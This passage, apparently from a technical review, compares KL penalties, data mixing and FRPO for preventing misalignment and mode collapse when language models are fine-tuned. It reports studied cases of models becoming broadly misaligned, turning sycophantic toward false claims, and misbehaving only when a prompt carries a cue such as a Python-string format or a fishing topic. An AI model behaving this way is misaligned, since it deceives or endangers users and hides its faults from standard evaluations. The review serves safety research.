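| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 30.0 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 44.6 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 | 29.4 | 39.5 |
| Interleaving | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 28.5 | 40.9 |
| Interleaving++ | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 | 36.1 | 40.3 |

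The KL penalty removed most of the misalignment and nearly all the incoherence, but it roughly halved learning within the domain and completely prevented the model from learning the swapped arithmetic. It did not impair the learning of Faroese. The original model's predictions were probably confident about the meaning of a plus sign and uncertain in Faroese, so learning Faroese may have needed fewer changes that incurred a large penalty. Interleaving++ prevented slightly more misalignment without clearly reducing learning, though it led to less coherent answers than the KL penalty did.

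The penalty also slowed reinforcement learning on GSM8K. A 3B model's accuracy rose from 66.3 to 90.7 per cent without a penalty and to 87.7 per cent with a coefficient of 0.1. With a coefficient of 1, it ended at 61.3 per cent, below its starting point. Interleaving 5 per cent of ordinary data gave 91.3 per cent.

A weaker penalty would have been enough for some datasets. At a coefficient of 0.03, misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code fell from 4.0 to 0.5 per cent, and the model still learned to write the code almost as well. But with legal advice, the same coefficient only reduced misalignment from 25.3 to 18.4 per cent. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can't know in advance whether a weaker penalty will be enough. Most of these figures come from single runs, so small differences between methods mean little.

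### Safety data as an anchor or as training data

Kaczér's penalty works directly against learning the task because it applies to the examples the model is supposed to learn. In *Selective Generalization* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues instead applied a KL penalty to separate alignment data. They trained Qwen3-8B to give bad medical advice and tried to keep it well behaved on other subjects. Their alignment data was about 300 helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) answers.

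Mixing HHH examples into the training data did not prevent misalignment. The model learned the HHH answers without behaving much better on other questions. Weighting the examples heavily enough to prevent misalignment made the model worse at the medical task. A KL penalty on the same examples gave a better trade-off. It also did better than more elaborate methods, such as removing the part of each update that conflicts with the alignment data.

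The researchers think the source of the answers explains much of the difference. Qwen had not generated the HHH answers, so the next-token loss taught it that dataset's habits, much as replayed web text did in Marek and colleagues' tests. The HHH set also came from preference data, and some of its preferred answers were better than the rejected ones but not especially good. Mixing worked better with a larger and more varied safety dataset.

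These caveats may explain why mixing did so much better in Kaczér's study, where 5 per cent of ordinary data was only about 270 examples. That study also supports the explanation about the source of the answers. When the researchers raised the share of added data to 20 per cent, 29.6 per cent of general answers were incoherent, compared with 14.5 per cent when the original model wrote the added answers.

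Azarbal and colleagues' second experiment shows how narrow the protection can be. They trained a 2B Gemma model on greatest-common-divisor problems. In some, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and the assistant confirmed it. The model got better at mathematics but also became sycophantic, agreeing with false claims about mathematics, capital cities and medicine that it could otherwise have corrected. Alignment data in which the assistant corrected mistakes about capital cities did not stop the model agreeing with wrong divisors; only corrections of wrong divisors did. Results varied a lot between runs. Plausibly, when the training data always reward agreement about divisors, examples about capitals do little to teach the model to treat a wrong divisor differently.

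### Misalignment that depends on a cue

Both studies measured misalignment with a standard set of general questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that a model can do well on these questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with benign chat answers. Even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time.

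When an instruction to format the answer as a Python string was added, GPT-4o's misalignment rate rose to 25.0 per cent, and to 22.3 per cent for a model trained on data containing only 20 per cent insecure code. The corresponding rates for GPT-4.1 were 43.3 and 31.2 per cent. Training afterwards on up to 10,000 benign examples did not remove the misalignment either.

The cue can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, 20 per cent of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o gave a misaligned answer 8.7 per cent of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, but never when the user was on a road trip.

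Dubiński and colleagues did not test a KL penalty. In principle, a penalty on ordinary chat prompts could leave the same gap, as in the earlier French example. Kaczér's penalty covers the fine-tuning prompts, where the cues occur, so it might leave less conditional misalignment. That would be a reason to accept somewhat less learning, but the effect needs to be tested.

### Preparing a model for later fine-tuning

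All these defences depend on the person doing the fine-tuning. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but a little further training without the penalty brought it back. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* tries to solve this during the original safety training. Its method, FRPO, trains a policy π to keep a high reward under the worst policy Q that later fine-tuning could reach within a KL limit ρ:

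max over π of { min over Q of E_Q[ r ] − β KL(π || π_ref) }, where KL(Q || π) ≤ ρ

For each prompt, the inner minimum leads to a simpler quantity to maximise:

−λ log E_π[ exp(−r/λ) ]

A smaller λ gives more weight to low-reward responses. As λ grows without limit, this becomes the ordinary average reward, and FRPO becomes GRPO.

Suppose one policy gets a safety reward of 1 on 90 per cent of its responses and 0 on the rest, while another gets 0.8 on every response. The first has the higher average, 0.9, but a later shift of 0.3 nats could raise its failures from 10 to 39 per cent and cut its average to 0.61. The second policy's average would stay at 0.8 however often it gave each of its responses. With λ = 0.2, the formula gives the first policy a score of 0.45 and the second 0.8, so training favours the second.

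The researchers set λ from the spread of rewards and the amount of drift they expect:

λ ≈ standard deviation of the reward / √(2ρ)

Ordinary fine-tuning mostly moved their models by 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token, and the models' helpfulness collapsed beyond 0.3. The safety rewards had a standard deviation of about 0.07, which gives a λ between 0.09 and 0.35, and they used 0.2.

Mistral and Qwen models of about 7 billion parameters were trained with FRPO or GRPO on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, then fine-tuned on general instructions or GSM8K. After fine-tuning, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models. Mistral reached 56.2 per cent on GSM8K when it started from FRPO and 55.5 when it started from GRPO, so the FRPO models did not keep their refusals by learning less. Weakening the KL penalty toward the original model during safety training helped FRPO find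 policies that held up better under fine-tuning, which suggests that staying close to the original model can make new behaviour less durable.

The advantage was less clear in other comparisons. When the later stage was reinforcement learning for helpfulness, FRPO models kept more of their safety but gained slightly less helpfulness. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, a Llama model that had unlearned unsafe responses stayed safer than the FRPO model. None of the later datasets was meant to remove safety training, so the results provide little evidence about a deliberate attack.

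The clearest numbers come from mathematics. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for correct answers and then fine-tuned it on 25,000 coding examples. MATH500 tests mathematics and MBPP+ tests coding, and the scores are percentages:

| Mathematics training | MATH500 before coding | MATH500 after coding | MBPP+ before coding | MBPP+ after coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0 | 42.3 | 57.1 | 62.5 |
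| FRPO, λ = 10 | 73.0 | 44.5 | 57.9 | 62.2 |
| FRPO, λ = 2 | 73.0 | 64.5 | 57.9 | 62.4 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.5 | 73.4 | 53.6 | 57.9 | 61.8 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.1 | 71.6 | 54.6 | 57.7 | 61.7 |

FRPO with λ = 2 retained 22 points more of the mathematics score than GRPO and learned as much coding. The best λ is ten times the value used for safety, as expected from the formula, because the rewards have about ten times the spread. But even the best FRPO model lost 8.5 points in mathematics, so a developer who controls the later stage still has reason to use an anchor there. In the safety experiments, replaying a few safety prompts with the model's own answers during fine-tuning protected the FRPO model further.

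### How a penalised policy becomes narrow

FRPO reduces variation in reward, which is different from variation in the answers. A model can earn a steady reward with many kinds of answer or with one. In mode collapse, a model concentrates on one or a few kinds of answer. Researchers disagree about whether a KL penalty prevents this.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives every response some probability if the reference does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. But that probability can be too small to matter. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that with common settings the optimum itself is narrow. At β = 0.001, a lead of 0.1 in reward multiplies a response's odds by more than 10⁴³.

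Equally rewarded responses, as noted earlier, keep their original odds at any β. If the rarer response earns more, the two end up equally likely only when

r_2 − r_1 = β ( log π_ref(y_1) − log π_ref(y_2) )

In one of GX-Chen's examples, the common response has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and the rare one has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely at β = 0.132, with the common response more likely above that value and the rare one more likely below it. Lowering β to 0.02 makes the rare response about 40,000 times as likely as the common one, which replaces one dominant answer with another.

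The team also trained a 3B Qwen model to answer either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across several values of β, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model preferred. The optimum never reverses the original odds between equally rewarded answers, so any run that settled on 2 must have failed to reach it. Chance during training therefore probably contributes to collapse, along with the shape of the optimum.

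GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, MARA, raises the reward for good answers that are rare under the reference. It picks a common good answer z and gives every other good answer y a reward of

r(z) + β log( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) )

If the reference model says 1 three times as often as 2 and β is 0.01, the reward for 2 becomes 1.011. The optimal policy then gives both answers equally often, and many MARA runs came close to an even split. However, the policy no longer keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among good answers, which a developer may have wanted to preserve.

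Other researchers would change different parts of the objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to the goal of maximising average reward. A KL penalty opposes that pressure without removing it, and needs careful tuning. The paper's method divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the final probabilities are proportional to the rewards. Two outcomes with rewards of 1 and 0.9 would get probabilities of about 53 and 47 per cent. *SAGE* changes the reference distribution to favour useful solutions that the original model rarely produces. This improved both accuracy on a single attempt and the chance of at least one correct answer in several attempts.

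*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the direction of the KL. It suggests using the reference policy restricted to correct answers as the target and minimising the forward KL from that target to the policy, which favours covering every kind of correct answer. This differs from adding a forward-KL penalty to the reward, which can still leave one strategy dominant. However, Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT, which is close to this proposal because it trained on correct samples from the initial model, caused severe forgetting.

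### Diversity with and without a penalty

A KL penalty often slows the loss of variety without stopping it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained models on coding with rewards based on the models' own certainty, which push them towards narrow output. On a 1.5B reasoning model, a penalty with β = 0.005 kept responses longer and more varied than no penalty, but output still collapsed later. On a 7B coding model, the penalty also slowed the loss of variety, but with two of the four rewards it did little to improve final accuracy.

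A stronger penalty can do more harm than good. *PrAg-PO* (2026) raised the penalty coefficient β to 0.04 in GRPO for mathematics, which delayed collapse but left accuracy well below that of the paper's own method, which varies the wording of the prompts. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its analysis, variety keeps falling without a penalty, while a penalty preserves some variety but lowers training accuracy. The penalty is worthwhile when the starting model is already capable, because the model's alternative outputs are worth keeping, but it mostly holds back learning when the starting model is weak.

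The result also depends on what counts as variety. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts and tested it on creative questions, using a different reward model from the one used in training. They built MARA on RLOO, and higher is better in every column:

| Model | Reward | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
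| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

After GRPO or RLOO, answers varied more in wording but less in meaning. The number of distinct kinds of answer fell by at most 0.13, less than the standard error of about 0.25. That drop is too small to call a "collapse", although the term fits the runs that could output only 1. MARA with forward KL produced the most distinct kinds of answer and the highest reward, but its answers still varied less in meaning than the original model's.
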